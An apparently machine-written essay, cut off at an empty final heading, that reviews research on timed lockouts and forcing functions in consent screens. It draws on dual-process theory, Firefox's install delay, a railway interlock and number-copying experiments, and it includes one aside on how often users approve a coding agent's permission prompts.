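# Timed lockouts and cognitive forcing functions in consent interfaces

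## Why people consent without thinking, and the idea of making them pause

A consent interface is the screen on which a person agrees or refuses, for example to share data or to let software act. Some designers build a pause into it. The simplest kind is a timed lockout, which disables a control, usually the confirm button, for a fixed period. Designers hope that a wait of a few seconds will make people think about what they are agreeing to instead of clicking by habit.

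When a parent signs a small child up for a learning app, a page between the registration form and the first game might explain what data the app collects and who may receive it. The parent could scroll to the bottom, press Accept and hand over the tablet within about ten seconds.

The ten seconds come from an experiment in *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* (Ma, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026). In it, 46 American parents saw a plain-text privacy policy of about 1,200 words for such an app and had to scroll to the end before continuing. The median viewing time was 10 seconds; reading the whole policy in that time would have required a pace of 120 words a second. On a six-question quiz straight afterwards, 8 of the 46 (17.4%) got at least five answers right, the study's threshold for understanding. The decision was hypothetical, and parents might have read for longer if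 their own child's data had been at stake. Still, understanding seems to have had almost no bearing on what they chose. Across the three versions of the screen that let parents agree whatever their score, 31 of the 32 who passed the quiz consented, as did 107 of the 110 who failed it.

People consent without thinking partly because they usually came for something else. *Designing Value-Centered Consent Interfaces* (Leimstädtner, Sörries and Müller-Birn, 2024), which studies how patients share medical data, treats consent as a secondary task that people complete without reviewing the privacy notice, because reviewing it would delay the service they want. The documents are also long. According to *Designing for Understanding* (2026), the terms of social media services average more than 6,000 words, or about 25 minutes of reading at an ordinary pace. Requests for consent are frequent as well.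 *ConsentDiff at Scale* (2025), a nine-month audit of 2,400 websites, found a consent banner in 61.4% of monthly snapshots overall and 76.1% of those in the European Union.

Layout also encourages people to consent, because one button usually leads straight to their goal and the others lead to more screens. *Senseful Consense* (2026) cites an analysis of the top 500 German websites in which 86% of the sites that offered a "reject" option used visual nudging to encourage acceptance. In *Okay, whatever* (2022), Habib, Li and colleagues had 1,109 people shop on a mock retail site with one of twelve cookie banners. When the banner's first screen held no cookie options, participants tended to accept everything and seemed less invested in the decision.

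In *The Privacy Placebo*, Guo and Wei (2026) call what the parent with the tablet was doing "performative scrolling", which means moving through text in a way that looks like careful reading. They argue that it lets people keep believing both that they ought to review their privacy choices and that they will probably accept anyway. They do not think this is irrational, because refusing takes effort, legal prose is hard to parse, and people usually gain less from reading boilerplate than from getting back to their task. Guo and Wei audited websites and did not observe users, so they are inferring motives rather than measuring them, but their explanation fits the ten seconds well.

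### Two kinds of processing, and what an error would be

Most writing on pauses in interfaces draws on dual-process theories, which divide thinking into two kinds. Heuristic processing, also called Type 1 or System 1, is fast judgement by habit or rule of thumb, as when a user always presses the blue button. Analytical processing, also called Type 2 or System 2, is slow, effortful reasoning that uses working memory, as when a user works out whether an insurer could obtain their location history and whether they would mind.

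Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede (2013) point out in *Cognitive debiasing 2*, a review of ways to correct doctors' reasoning, that the vast majority of daily decisions involve heuristic processing and that nobody could live without it. It is a problem only when it leads to mistakes. In the fields the theory came from, a mistake is clear because a diagnosis or a copied number is either right or wrong, but no answer to a data-sharing request is correct for everyone.

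A heuristic error in consent is a choice made by habit that differs from the one the same person would make after understanding the terms and weighing them against what they care about. Suppose a hospital invites patients to donate their records to research, and two patients press Agree after two seconds. One would gladly give the records to any scientist, while the other would be dismayed to learn that psychiatric notes were included. Only the second has made an error. A third patient, who cares a good deal about medical research but refuses by reflex, has made the opposite error. Neither speed nor a high acceptance rate alone shows that people have made such errors, and lowering the acceptance rate does not by itself improve anyone's decision.

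### Three yardsticks

Consent choices have no correct answer to check against, so researchers have used three other measures of whether a pause helped. A result on one measure does not imply the same result on another.

The most direct measure is comprehension, or whether people understood the terms. Ma and colleagues measured it with a quiz on matters such as how a parent can have a child's data deleted and how the company settles disputes. Such a quiz tests people on the terms the researchers thought important, minutes after they saw them. It cannot show whether people used that knowledge when deciding whether to consent.

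Value congruence is how closely a decision matches what the person says they care about. Leimstädtner and colleagues take it from research on medical decisions, where an informed decision needs both relevant knowledge and a fit with the patient's values. They regard the fit as the key component, because a well-informed choice that goes against the patient's values is still a poor one. Value congruence comes closest to the definition of error given above, but it relies heavily on people describing their own values, which they may be vague about or may never have considered.

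The third yardstick, errors caught, applies only where something on the screen is plainly wrong. In *Now Check Your Input*, Gould, Cox and colleagues (2016) had people copy six-digit numbers and measured whether they confirmed a number that did not match the original. The researchers secretly altered some of the entries because people mistype digits too rarely (about 0.2% of the time) for a small study to rely on natural errors. Giving software permission to act can be more like this task than like agreeing to share data. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which argues for replacing manual approval with an automated check, reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. It also reports that only 143 of 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) stopped a dangerous command planted among the prompts.

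Different measures of thoughtful consent can easily give different results. A person can pass a comprehension quiz and then accept out of impatience, or read nothing and happen to choose in line with their values. Catching a mistyped digit takes much less thought than deciding how one feels about data brokers, because it only requires comparing two strings.

Much of the case for making people pause rests on experiments with AI systems that give advice, where researchers distinguish trust from reliance. Trust is a person's stated confidence in a system, measured by questionnaire. Reliance is following the system's advice, measured by observing what people do. Overreliance is following the advice when it is wrong. Someone may rate a system as mediocre and still accept its every suggestion, because checking takes time and the suggestion is already there. Consent research also finds a gap between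 what people report and what they do. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, 81.5% of the parents who saw the plain-text policy agreed afterwards that they understood the app's privacy terms, but only 17.4% had passed the quiz.

### Hospitals, signal boxes and software

The word "forcing" came into this field from medicine. Croskerry (2003), in *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking*, argued that most diagnostic errors in emergency departments stem from faulty thinking and that doctors can learn to prevent them through metacognition, or thinking about their own thinking. A doctor who knows that doctors tend to make snap judgements in a certain kind of case adopts a rule for such cases and applies it deliberately. One familiar rule is to exclude the worst possible diagnosis before settling on a more likely one.

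Ten years later, Croskerry and colleagues placed these strategies within a wider family of forcing functions, which they ordered by strength. A strong example is removing concentrated potassium solutions from hospital wards so that nobody can give one by mistake. Explicit if-then rules are weaker, and mere encouragement is the weakest. Cognitive forcing strategies are a special case because doctors impose them on themselves.

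Training clinicians in debiasing and cognitive forcing strategies has had uneven results. The *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial on paediatric bipolar disorder in which mental health professionals trained in cognitive errors and debiasing made fewer diagnostic mistakes. It also describes a study in which training medical students in cognitive forcing strategies made no difference to their errors. Ginsburg (2025), in *Cognitive Errors and Debiasing*, judges the research on bias training to be mixed but tending towards a benefit. This is modest support for cognitive forcing in medicine, where doctors choose the rule and know the reason for it. Interface designers instead impose the pause on users, who may see a greyed-out button and think the website is slow.

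Railway signalling has a closer mechanical precedent. In June 1935 a signalman at Welwyn Garden City, north of London, accepted a second train into a section of track that the first had not yet left, and fourteen people died in the collision. The railway company responded with an interlock, described in Lymm Observatory's *LNER and BR(ER) block instruments*, that prevented a signalman who had declared the line clear for one train from doing so again until equipment on the track had registered that train passing. Trains are sometimes cancelled after a signalman has announced them, so he also needed a way to release the interlock by hand, and the engineers made the release slow. He had to wind a handle for around two minutes, which was supposed to be long enough to make one think, according to Lymm Observatory's *Welwyn release (manual time release)*. Science Museum Group's *welwyn control*,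 the catalogue entry for a surviving example, gives the same purpose.

The device, also known as the Welwyn Winder, slowed an unusual and dangerous act, overriding a safety system, and did not affect routine signalling, whereas a delay on a cookie banner slows a routine act. The winder could also be defeated. According to Lymm Observatory's *circuit 1A*, in the original form of one circuit a signalman could wind the handle just far enough to release the interlock and leave it there, which permanently disabled the protection.

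Gould and colleagues used the signalman's winder as a model for lockouts in software. Their example was Firefox, which makes users wait a moment before they install an extension that might be malicious. They saw the enforced wait as an alternative to the "Are you sure?" box, which people skip or ignore. They expected it to work because people may have little else to do during a lockout, so they might as well check. They also worried that the signalman might read a newspaper as he wound.

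By then interface researchers were using a broader term, design friction, for an obstacle that a designer deliberately adds to an interface to slow or interrupt an action. Gould, Chuang and colleagues (2021), in *A Special Interest Group on Designed and Engineered Friction in Interaction*, acknowledge that the term has no clear definition and that it is uncertain whether a friction has to be effective to count as one. Their examples include a countdown between pressing "post" on Facebook and the post appearing, which prevented some accidental posts but irritated some of the people it helped, and a Twitter message to users who were about to share a link they had not opened.

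*Design Frictions for Mindful Interactions* (Cox, Gould and colleagues, 2016) made the fullest early argument for friction. It argued that effortless interaction can also be mindless, at a time when usability experts had long treated every obstacle as a defect. Cox and her colleagues proposed the microboundary, a small obstacle before an action that gives people a moment to reflect. They compared it to keeping a credit card in a block of ice, so that the owner has to wait for it to thaw before using it and may reconsider the purchase. They argued that manipulative designs keep people in System 1 (fast, automatic thinking), whereas a microboundary moves them into System 2 (slower, deliberate thinking).

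They claimed three benefits for it. The first was accuracy, as when people copy numbers more carefully. The second was help in following a desired course of action without relying on willpower alone. They argued that having to photograph a slice of cake for a food diary makes a person decide whether to eat it. The third was acting in line with one's values. Their evidence for this included interviews with office workers who had installed a separate app for work email so that they wouldn't drift into answering it on a Saturday night. Those workers had created the obstacle themselves, to serve an aim they already had. None of the examples concerned consent to data sharing, and the central claim, that a short delay changes the kind of thinking people do, was mostly an assumption that later researchers have had to test.

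Leimstädtner and colleagues brought the medical and software traditions together for consent interfaces, using "cognitive forcing function" as an umbrella term for designs that interrupt a quick judgement to make the person reason before going on. A timed lockout is one candidate. Another is a reflection prompt, a message that invites the person to reconsider a choice, with or without a timed lockout. The term describes what the designer intends, and whether making people wait also makes them think has to be tested.

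### Holding back the button and holding back the advice

Researchers have used the term "cognitive forcing function" for two interventions that work at different moments. In a consent interface, the delay usually falls on the confirm button. The person has already seen the request and picked an answer, and the lockout stops them from submitting it for a few seconds without giving them any new information. The pause can help only if they reconsider their choice, and they may just watch the countdown instead.

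In the experiments on AI-assisted decisions, the system can delay its advice instead. The person sees a problem, such as a medical case or a plate of food whose nutrients they have to judge, but has to wait for the recommendation, so they can't accept it right away. They may sit idle during the wait, but if they form their own judgement, they can compare the recommendation with it.

Medicine distinguished between giving people more time and limiting what they see early on before software designers conflated the two. Croskerry and colleagues list "slowing down" and "exposure control" as separate remedies for biased judgement. Slowing down includes the planned time-out in an operating theatre, when the team stops before going on. Exposure control means limiting the information that might sway doctors before they have formed a judgement, as when an emergency physician leaves the nurse's notes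 unread until after examining the patient. A few extra seconds in front of a finished consent form give the user more time, but they don't give the user a first opinion that nobody else has influenced, which the physician gets by leaving the notes unread.

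## How a timed lockout works and how long it should last

A few extra seconds are easy to build into a consent interface. A short script switches the confirm button off and switches it on again when a timer runs out. Suppose the hospital that invites patients to donate their records to research adds a five-second lockout to its form. A patient who agrees then passes through six states:

1. The choice is open, and the patient selects "Share my records".
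2. The patient presses Confirm for the first time.
3. The button turns grey and stops responding.
4. A countdown runs from five to zero, perhaps next to a reflection prompt such as "Is this what you want?"
5. The button becomes active again.
6. The patient presses it a second time, and the hospital records the choice.

Any benefit from the lockout itself must come during the countdown, and a few design details determine whether it can.

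### Details that change what a lockout does

The timer can start when the page loads instead of at the first press. A patient who reads for more than five seconds then finds the button ready and never learns there was a lockout, so only the fastest clickers have to wait. But this also lets through people who read very little. The parents in the experiment by Ma and colleagues spent a median of ten seconds on the privacy policy, so a five-second timer running from page load would have expired before most of them reached the button. A timer that starts at the first press delays everyone, including careful readers, after they have settled on an answer.

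Designers also decide whether patients can change their selection during the wait. If the form freezes the selection, a patient who has second thoughts after two seconds can't act on them until the countdown ends. If the selection stays editable, designers must decide whether changing it restarts the timer. A restart ensures that nobody confirms an answer they have not paused over, but it also discourages people from changing their minds by making them wait another five seconds. Letting the timer run on seems better.

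It is harder to decide whether to delay refusal as well. If the interface delays only acceptance, impatient patients can skip the wait by refusing. Refusals might then rise without anyone having thought harder, and researchers counting them would have trouble telling considered refusals from irritated ones. Patients who care about medical research but refuse by reflex would also not have to pause. Delaying both answers avoids these problems, but it makes people who want to protect their data wait. Legal rules on making refusal as easy as acceptance also affect the choice.

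Finally, the patient may leave the window. If the timer keeps running, they can read their email and come back to a working button. Pausing the timer prevents this, but it also delays a patient who opened another tab to look up what "pseudonymised" means, and the script can't detect when a patient is looking at their phone instead.

### What Firefox's delay is for

Gould and colleagues presented Firefox's installation delay as a modern counterpart to the signalman's winder, a device for making people stop and think. The public bug reports of Mozilla, which makes Firefox, record a different reason for the delay.

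The delay goes back to a security hole that a contributor, jruderman, reported in 2002 in *pop up XPInstall/security dialog when user is about to click*. He observed that a website able to predict when and where a visitor will click can get that visitor to install software. His demonstration was a game that called for double-clicks and opened a permission dialog on the first click, so that the second could land on the button that granted permission. Other versions of the attack had players hold down a key to shoot, or type a word containing the letter "y", when the same key would accept a dialog. Victims of these attacks don't make even a hasty decision, because the dialog appears faster than they can react to it.

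As a remedy, jruderman preferred to keep the Install button inactive for about a second after the dialog gained focus, meaning after it became the window that receives clicks and keystrokes. If the timer had started when the dialog opened, a site could have opened the dialog behind another window, let the time run out and then brought it to the front at a convenient moment. The developers settled on two seconds in 2004, and jruderman insisted when reviewing the code that Cancel stay active throughout. Some early users noticed the wait and assumed that Mozilla wanted them to read the dialog before clicking, which jruderman called "a good side effect of the fix".

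So Mozilla built the delay to guard against mistimed and hijacked clicks, and any reading that people did during it was a side benefit. Even people close to the project confused the two purposes. In the 2010 request *Remove countdown from add-on install dialog*, jboriss asked Mozilla to drop the countdown. One commenter objected that the delay served as an "Are you sure?" prompt, and another pointed out that it was there because of the race between the click and the dialog. The developers eventually declined the request.

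The lockout's purpose also determines its length. A commenter in that discussion said people take 100 to 300 milliseconds to move a hand after seeing something, and recommended a delay of 500 to 1,000 milliseconds. In 2017, aswan passed on the same reasoning in *Add delay before an action can be taken on a persistent notification*, explaining that people can't begin to react until they see the prompt, so a delay that runs before then doesn't protect them. A developer in that thread preferred one second to half a second and called the original two seconds "ridiculous". The default was one second by Firefox 102, according to Tenable's *CIS Mozilla Firefox 102 ESR v1.0.0 Windows Level1.audit*, a security checklist for administrators that recommends two. Nobody in these discussions considered how long a person needs to weigh a decision.

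The first version of Mozilla's delay had no countdown, and the inactive button confused people, so the developers added one. Even then, a user reported the inactive button to Mozilla as a fault. The countdown may also have made the wait feel longer. Commenters on the request from jboriss complained of a five-second delay, until a developer explained that the delay was set to two seconds. The display counted in half-seconds and started one step too high, so people were probably watching a two-second wait count down from five.

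By 2017 the developer who disliked the two-second delay wanted no visible sign of it. The browser would ignore a click that came too early, and the button would work by the time a user had read the prompt and moved the mouse. An invisible delay suits a defence against hijacked clicks, which works best when honest users never notice it, but a lockout meant to prompt reflection has to be noticed, or at least last long enough to get in the way. Firefox's success in blocking stray clicks therefore doesn't show that waiting makes people think.

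Mozilla's bug reports also show how easily a timer goes wrong. Mozilla (2016) disclosed that on Apple computers the delay on the download dialog was too short to stop the second half of a double-click. According to a report to Mozilla, a user who waited out the countdown, cancelled and reopened the dialog found the Install button already active. CIRCL's *CVE-2024-2609 (GCVE-0-2024-2609)* (2024), an entry in a database of software flaws, records that the delay on Firefox's permission prompts could run out while the window was not in focus. Mozilla treats such flaws as security vulnerabilities. Mozilla (2025) listed a warning page with no delay among the problems fixed in Firefox 140 and rated its impact as low.

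Firefox's installation and upload dialogs delay only the button that accepts. Zuehlcke's test code for the upload dialog checks that the delay blocks Upload but not Cancel. In 2017, a developer in the thread that aswan opened noted that Firefox's pop-up notifications, which include requests to use the camera, had a half-second delay before the user could take any action. Delaying only one answer clearly makes sense when that answer can install malware and the other changes nothing. When the request is to share medical records, neither answer is safe for everyone.

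### Timers, grey buttons and accessibility

In the original bug report, jruderman worried that a timer might be bad for accessibility. The relevant rule for websites is a success criterion in the World Wide Web Consortium's (W3C's) Web Content Accessibility Guidelines. W3C's *Understanding SC 2.2.1 Timing Adjustable (Level A)* explains that a page with a time limit must normally let users turn the limit off beforehand, adjust it to at least ten times its default length, or extend it after a warning. The exceptions are limits longer than 20 hours, real-time events such as auctions, and limits so essential that extending them would invalidate the activity.

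The criterion is aimed at deadlines, such as one that makes a slow typist lose a half-completed form. A lockout sets a minimum time, so it doesn't reduce anyone's reading time. However, W3C counts any process that happens after a set time without the user initiating it as a time limit, and this arguably includes a button that becomes active automatically. A cautious designer could let people turn the lockout off in advance, but the habitual clickers it is meant for would presumably be the first to do so. The criterion plainly applies to a countdown that ends by accepting the default option on the user's behalf, because that is a deadline for refusing. It doesn't apply to Firefox's own dialogs, because it covers limits set by web pages, not by the browser.

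People also differ in how much they can take in during a fixed lockout. W3C notes that people with low vision need more time to find things on a screen, blind people using screen readers may need longer to understand a layout, and people with cognitive or language limitations need longer to read. In five seconds, a fast reader might read a short summary twice while a screen reader is still speaking the first line.

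In a timed lockout, the greyed-out button causes more trouble than the timer. U.S. Web Design System's *Disabled States Research Findings 2023* (2023), from the team that maintains design standards for American government websites, reviewed the literature and recommended against disabled controls altogether, because they often have poor colour contrast, give no useful feedback and behave differently from one browser to another. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines do not require sufficient contrast for disabled controls, as the consultancy Axess Lab complains, although the words on an inactive button may tell the user what is going on. Government of British Columbia's *Disabled Button* advises designers to keep the button enabled and show a message explaining why the user can't proceed.

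A lockout can also cause problems for people who navigate by keyboard, because the Tab key skips any button with the standard "disabled" attribute. A patient who has just pressed Confirm by keyboard may lose their place on the page when the button is disabled, and may then tab past it without learning that it will become available again.

A fairly simple way around this is to leave the button in the Tab sequence, mark it with the attribute "aria-disabled", which makes screen readers announce it as unavailable, and have the script ignore any press that comes too soon. Firefox's permission prompts already work similarly. A developer in the thread that aswan opened suggested that the browser could record when a prompt appeared and ignore clicks until enough time had passed. A consent lockout would also need a line of text saying why nothing happened and when the button will work. It should probably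 not have a screen reader announce every second of the countdown, since the announcements would interrupt the terms the person is supposed to be considering.

### Why people might use the wait

The best-developed theory of why people might think during a lockout comes from research on puzzles. O'Hara and Payne (1999), in *Planning and the user interface*, started from the idea that people weigh the effort of planning against the time and effort of acting. When moves are quick and easy, trying things out is easier than working out a solution in one's head. Planning becomes worthwhile when each move takes more time or effort, because it saves moves.

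They tested this on the eight-puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a small frame until they are in order. The computer locked the player out for a while after every move. With this delay, people planned more and solved the puzzle in fewer moves. The same happened in a further experiment, using a task that resembled office administration. According to Gould and colleagues, seven-second lockouts produced more careful planning than three-second ones.

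A lockout gives players two reasons to plan more. First, each move they avoid saves them a whole lockout, so a good plan is worth more. Second, thinking during a lockout doesn't delay them, because they can't act anyway. Ordinarily, each second of thinking delays finishing by a second, and people stop when another second no longer seems worth it. During a lockout, even a small expected benefit is reason enough to keep thinking.

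An older experiment suggests that the benefit has a limit. Seven, Boehm and Watson (1971), in *A Study of User Behavior in Problemsolving with an Interactive Computer*, gave 20 people a planning problem on an early interactive computer system and locked 12 of them out between trials. Those with a five-minute lockout did better work in less time than those with free access. An eight-minute lockout was disruptive, especially for experienced users. The groups were tiny and the waits were far longer than any website could impose, so only the general pattern is relevant here.

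Lockouts can help with routine work too. In *Recovering from an interruption*, Brumby, Cox and colleagues (2013) interrupted people with mental arithmetic while they were entering data in a fixed sequence of steps. In one experiment, people who would lose a lot of time if they made an error resumed the task more slowly and made fewer errors. In another, a ten-second lockout after the arithmetic kept people from resuming quickly, and errors on resumption fell significantly. Here the wait probably helped by giving people time to remember where they had been.

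In all these experiments, the lockout came before an action that people still had to work out, and thinking helped them find a shorter solution or a correct next step. The confirm button on a consent form comes after the work is done. Thinking during the wait can't help a patient finish sooner, and it may reveal a reason to start again. Gould and colleagues recognized that the theory did not straightforwardly cover this case, but they still expected people to check their work while they waited.

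That prediction fails as soon as there is something else to do. Task switching has a cost, since a person has to turn to the other activity and then find their place again, and this cost is much the same for a short wait as for a long one. In a one-second lockout it uses up all the time available, but in a ten-second lockout it leaves most of the wait free. Gould and colleagues make the argument in words, and a little algebra shows what it depends on. Let *a* be the value of each second spent on something else, *c* the fixed cost of leaving and returning, and *B* the value of checking, which has a ceiling because nobody gains much from checking the same number twice. Over a lockout of *d* seconds, leaving is worth *ad* − *c* and staying is worth *B*, so leaving wins once

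*d* > (*B* + *c*) / *a*.

People who care about the answer have a high *B* and will stay through a longer wait, while people in the middle of an entertaining conversation have a high *a* and will leave sooner. The formula doesn't cover people who check quickly and then look at their phones, but this behavior does no harm.

Leaving can make the check worse as well as delay it. Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014), in *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, found that interruptions averaging 2.8 seconds doubled the rate at which people lost their place in a sequence of steps, and interruptions averaging 4.4 seconds tripled it. Other kinds of error did not increase. This effect is probably small in a consent form with one question, because there are few steps to lose track of.

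### Copying numbers in a laboratory and at home

Gould and colleagues tested both halves of the argument in two experiments that used the number-copying task. They planted errors by swapping two of the middle digits. After typing a number, a participant pressed Tab, which moved the number to a second field and displayed an instruction to check it. The participant could correct the number there, with the original still in view, but could not press Confirm until the lockout ended.

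The first experiment tested 33 psychology students in laboratory cubicles, though the researchers later excluded one. Each student copied 240 numbers, 16 of them deliberately altered, with a lockout of zero, three or six seconds after each number. Students without a lockout missed 66% of the altered numbers, compared with 38% for those with a three-second lockout and 34% for those with six seconds. All three conditions included the instruction to check, so the improvement came from the added time rather than the instruction. Similarly, in an earlier study cited in the paper, an extra checking step without an enforced wait did not reduce errors.

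Nearly all of the improvement came with the first three seconds, which makes sense because comparing two six-digit numbers takes only a moment. But each group had only ten or eleven students, and individual students missed anywhere from none to all of the 16 planted errors. The average was 7, with a standard deviation of 6. The researchers analysed the counts with Poisson regression, which assumes much less spread (a standard deviation of about 2.6 for an average of 7). They report that they tested for excess spread and found no need to correct for it, but they still seem to overstate the statistical significance of their results. The small gap between three and six seconds could easily be chance.

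Students with a lockout also caught a larger share of their own typing mistakes. Those without one caught 30 of 64, those with three seconds caught 50 of 59, and those with six seconds caught 60 of 78. The first two groups each made 2,464 unaltered entries and typed about equally well, but the group without a lockout confirmed 34 wrong numbers and the three-second group confirmed 9. By a rough estimate, the three-second group therefore waited a little over two hours in total to avoid 25 errors, or about five minutes for each. That wait would be well worth it on a pump delivering chemotherapy but excessive on an expenses form.

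No student switched to another window during a lockout. They had little to switch to, and an experimenter had asked them to check, so they may have just been complying. Gould and colleagues raise this possibility and ran a second experiment because of it.

For that experiment, the researchers recruited 202 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and kept the data from 195. Participants worked unobserved on their own computers for two dollars. Each copied 80 numbers, eight of which were altered. The researchers used 101 lockout lengths instead of three, ranging from zero to ten seconds in steps of a tenth of a second, and assigned two people to each.

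Longer lockouts still reduced the number of planted errors that people missed online, but by less than in the laboratory. The regression implies about 11% fewer misses for each additional second in the laboratory, compared with about 5% online. Over six seconds, that cuts misses by roughly half in the laboratory and a quarter online. Differences between people were much larger than the effect of lockout length, which accounted for only 3% of the variation. Forty-nine people found none of the errors planted in their entries, and 37 found all of them.

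Task switching rose steeply with the length of the lockout. The software recorded each time a participant moved to another tab or program, and 91 of the 195 participants did so during a lockout, 880 times in all. It could not detect people who picked up a phone or watched television, so the researchers also checked how long participants took to press Confirm after the lockout ended. The average was about two seconds, but two participants averaged more than ten, which suggests that their attention was elsewhere.

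Most participants found the wait frustrating, and longer waits were more frustrating. In the paper's regression, each extra second raised the odds of reporting greater frustration by about a quarter. Participants also tended to agree strongly that they had used the time to check their entries, which seems inconsistent with how many planted errors they missed.

One student in the laboratory and three online participants used the lockout to type rather than to check. They entered a single digit, pressed Tab to start the timer, and entered the other five digits while it ran. The researchers excluded all four for departing from the instructions, but their behavior still illustrates the theory well, since they spent the wait on whatever let them finish soonest.

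Gould and colleagues attribute the weaker effect online to task switching. This is plausible, but the paper does not report whether the people who switched were the ones who missed more errors. Someone could have checked a number in two seconds and spent the remaining eight on something else. The online participants were also older on average than those in the other experiment, copied a third as many numbers, and were working for money, which gave them a reason to hurry.

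### Working out a duration

According to the paper's regression, a participant should make fewer than one switch over the whole session with a lockout of up to 512 milliseconds, fewer than two with up to 3,081, fewer than three with up to 4,585, fewer than five with up to 6,478 and fewer than ten with up to 9,048.

These thresholds make it possible to recover the equation behind them, which the paper does not print in full. The model is exponential, with a published slope of 0.00027 per millisecond. Since the expected number of switches reaches one at 512 milliseconds, the constant must be about −0.14. For a lockout of *d* milliseconds, the expected number of switches over 80 trials is then approximately

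exp(−0.14 + 0.00027*d*).

This is a reconstruction, but it reproduces the other four thresholds to within about ten milliseconds. Averaged over lockouts from zero to ten seconds, it gives 4.5 switches per person, which matches the 880 switches that 195 people made.

For a five-second lockout, the exponent is −0.14 + 1.35 = 1.21, which gives about 3.4 switches. For ten seconds, it is 2.56, which gives about 13, so doubling the lockout nearly quadruples the switching. The table below lists these figures with the waiting time and the reduction in missed errors, calculated from the slope of the online regression.

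| Lockout | Expected switches over 80 trials | Total waiting time | Missed errors, compared with no lockout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1.1 | 1 min 20 s | 5% fewer |
| 3 seconds | 2.0 | 4 min | 14% fewer |
| 5 seconds | 3.4 | 6 min 40 s | 22% fewer |
| 7 seconds | 5.8 | 9 min 20 s | 29% fewer |
| 10 seconds | 13 | 13 min 20 s | 39% fewer |

The figures in the last column keep improving, even though the paper warns that long lockouts are likely to have little benefit. Accuracy might get worse beyond some duration, since a regression with a single slope can't reveal a turning point, but Gould and colleagues did not show that it does. Their case against long lockouts is still reasonable, but it rests on the switching, the frustration and the time lost. For a task like theirs, around three seconds looks sensible, because at that duration the laboratory group had gained nearly all of its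 improvement and the online participants were still mostly staying on the task.

The switching figures are also rough. The equation predicts 0.87 switches during a lockout of zero seconds, which is impossible, so the paper's half-second threshold means very little. At five seconds it predicts 3.4 switches, or about one lockout in 24, but this average describes few participants. More than half never switched during a lockout, while 26 switched ten times or more. Designers can therefore expect most people to stay and a minority to leave often.

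Applying these findings to consent requires even more caution. A person copying a number can find a mismatch in a couple of seconds, but a patient deciding about medical records has nothing on the screen to compare the choice with. They would have to recall the terms, imagine who might use the records and work out how much they mind. Extra time might therefore keep helping for longer than it did for people copying numbers, or it might not help at all if the patient never read the terms.

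The participants also saw the same lockout 80 or 240 times in one sitting and soon knew how long it would last. A patient might see it once and not know whether the page has frozen, or might see similar ones on many sites over the following weeks, and any effect may have worn off by then. The patient is not paid per task either, though they may be just as keen to get to the next screen.

Reading speed limits what even a long lockout can do. The reading time quoted earlier for social media terms is roughly four words a second, and at that pace the 1,200-word policy for the children's app would take five minutes. The ten-second lockout researchers have tried on a consent screen allows time for about 40 words. A five-second lockout allows about 20, so anything the patient is supposed to reconsider during it has to fit into a single sentence.

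## Whether a forced pause makes people reason more carefully

A sentence beside a countdown can change a person's decision only if the person thinks about what it says. Designers of timed lockouts generally assume that people will, because the lockout blocks their fast response and analytical processing then takes over. Psychologists have tested this assumption mostly on reasoning problems with right answers, and the results have supported it rather poorly.

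### The default-interventionist model

The assumption comes from what psychologists call the default-interventionist model. Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, defend a version in which fast, autonomous processes produce a default response that stands unless slower reasoning intervenes. (This default is a thought, not a box that a designer has ticked in advance.)

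Bago and De Neys (2017), in *Fast logic?*, explain the model with a puzzle. A thousand people attend an event, five of them professional boxers and the rest IT technicians. All you know about one of them is that the person is strong. Is this more likely to be a boxer or a technician? According to the model, people answer in up to four steps:

1. The word "strong" triggers a stereotype, and "boxer" comes to mind at once.
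2. The person can accept that answer with no further effort, and most people do.
3. Alternatively, the person starts analytical processing and takes into account that technicians vastly outnumber boxers.
4. If this reasoning succeeds, "technician" replaces "boxer". If it fails or the person gives up, the first answer stands.

A lockout stops people from acting immediately on their first answer, which gives them an opportunity to take the third step but doesn't make them take it. Analytical processing is optional in the model, and people skip it both because they are in a hurry and because it is hard work. De Neys (2022), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, thinks the theory is weak on this point. Anyone who divides thinking into two kinds has to explain how people know when to switch between them, and he argues that the leading explanations fail because they assume that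 intuition can't produce the answer that deliberation would reach.

The model's defenders also make a narrower claim than designers sometimes suppose. Their claim concerns problems in which a tempting answer conflicts with a rule of logic or probability. They accept that people can guess correctly without thinking or go wrong by thinking too much.

Some of the older evidence for the model came from experiments that hurried people. In one that Bago and De Neys describe, people who had two seconds to judge a logical argument made more errors than people with unlimited time. This suggests that good answers take time, but it doesn't show that people think of the wrong answer first and then correct it. It also doesn't show that people benefit from more time than they would have taken anyway, which is what a lockout gives them.

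### First answers that are already right

Bago and De Neys had people answer each problem twice, once with the first answer that came to mind and again after thinking for as long as they liked. They ran four online experiments with about a hundred people each, using puzzles like the one about the boxers and logical arguments with believable but invalid conclusions. People told to answer quickly might still stop to reason, so three of the experiments made that harder. One imposed a three-second deadline, roughly the time people needed to read a problem and click. Another had participants hold a pattern of dots in memory while they gave their first answer, and a third did both.

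When people ended up with the right answer to a puzzle like the boxers, they had already given it the first time in 74.8% of cases. For the logical arguments, the figure was 87.6%. People therefore did not usually reach the right answer by correcting a wrong one. Neither the deadline nor the memory task made correct first answers less common, so people were probably not deliberating before they gave them. Some of these answers were presumably lucky guesses, since each problem offered only two options. But people did much better on matched problems without a trap, which they would not have done if they were always guessing.

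In the same data, the second look raised the share of correct answers only from 33% to 40% on the puzzles and from 46% to 48% on the arguments. People corrected about one in seven of their wrong first answers on the puzzles and one in nine on the arguments, but they also sometimes replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

A quick decision to share data may already suit the person, in which case a pause won't improve it. The theory also doesn't predict how more thought will change people's choices. As De Neys notes, some researchers believe that people are selfish by impulse and generous on reflection, while others believe the reverse. An analysis he cites found that limiting deliberation in experiments increased generous choices by only 3.1% on average. Donating medical records to research is partly an act of generosity, so a designer can't tell from the theory whether a pause should raise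 or lower the number of patients who agree.

People may also spend the extra time justifying a choice they have already made. The two-response experiments are consistent with this but don't establish it, because a person who kept their first answer may have defended it, checked it or not thought about it at all. This concern is more serious when people want a particular conclusion, as a parent does when a child is waiting for a game to start.

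### Adding time and nothing else

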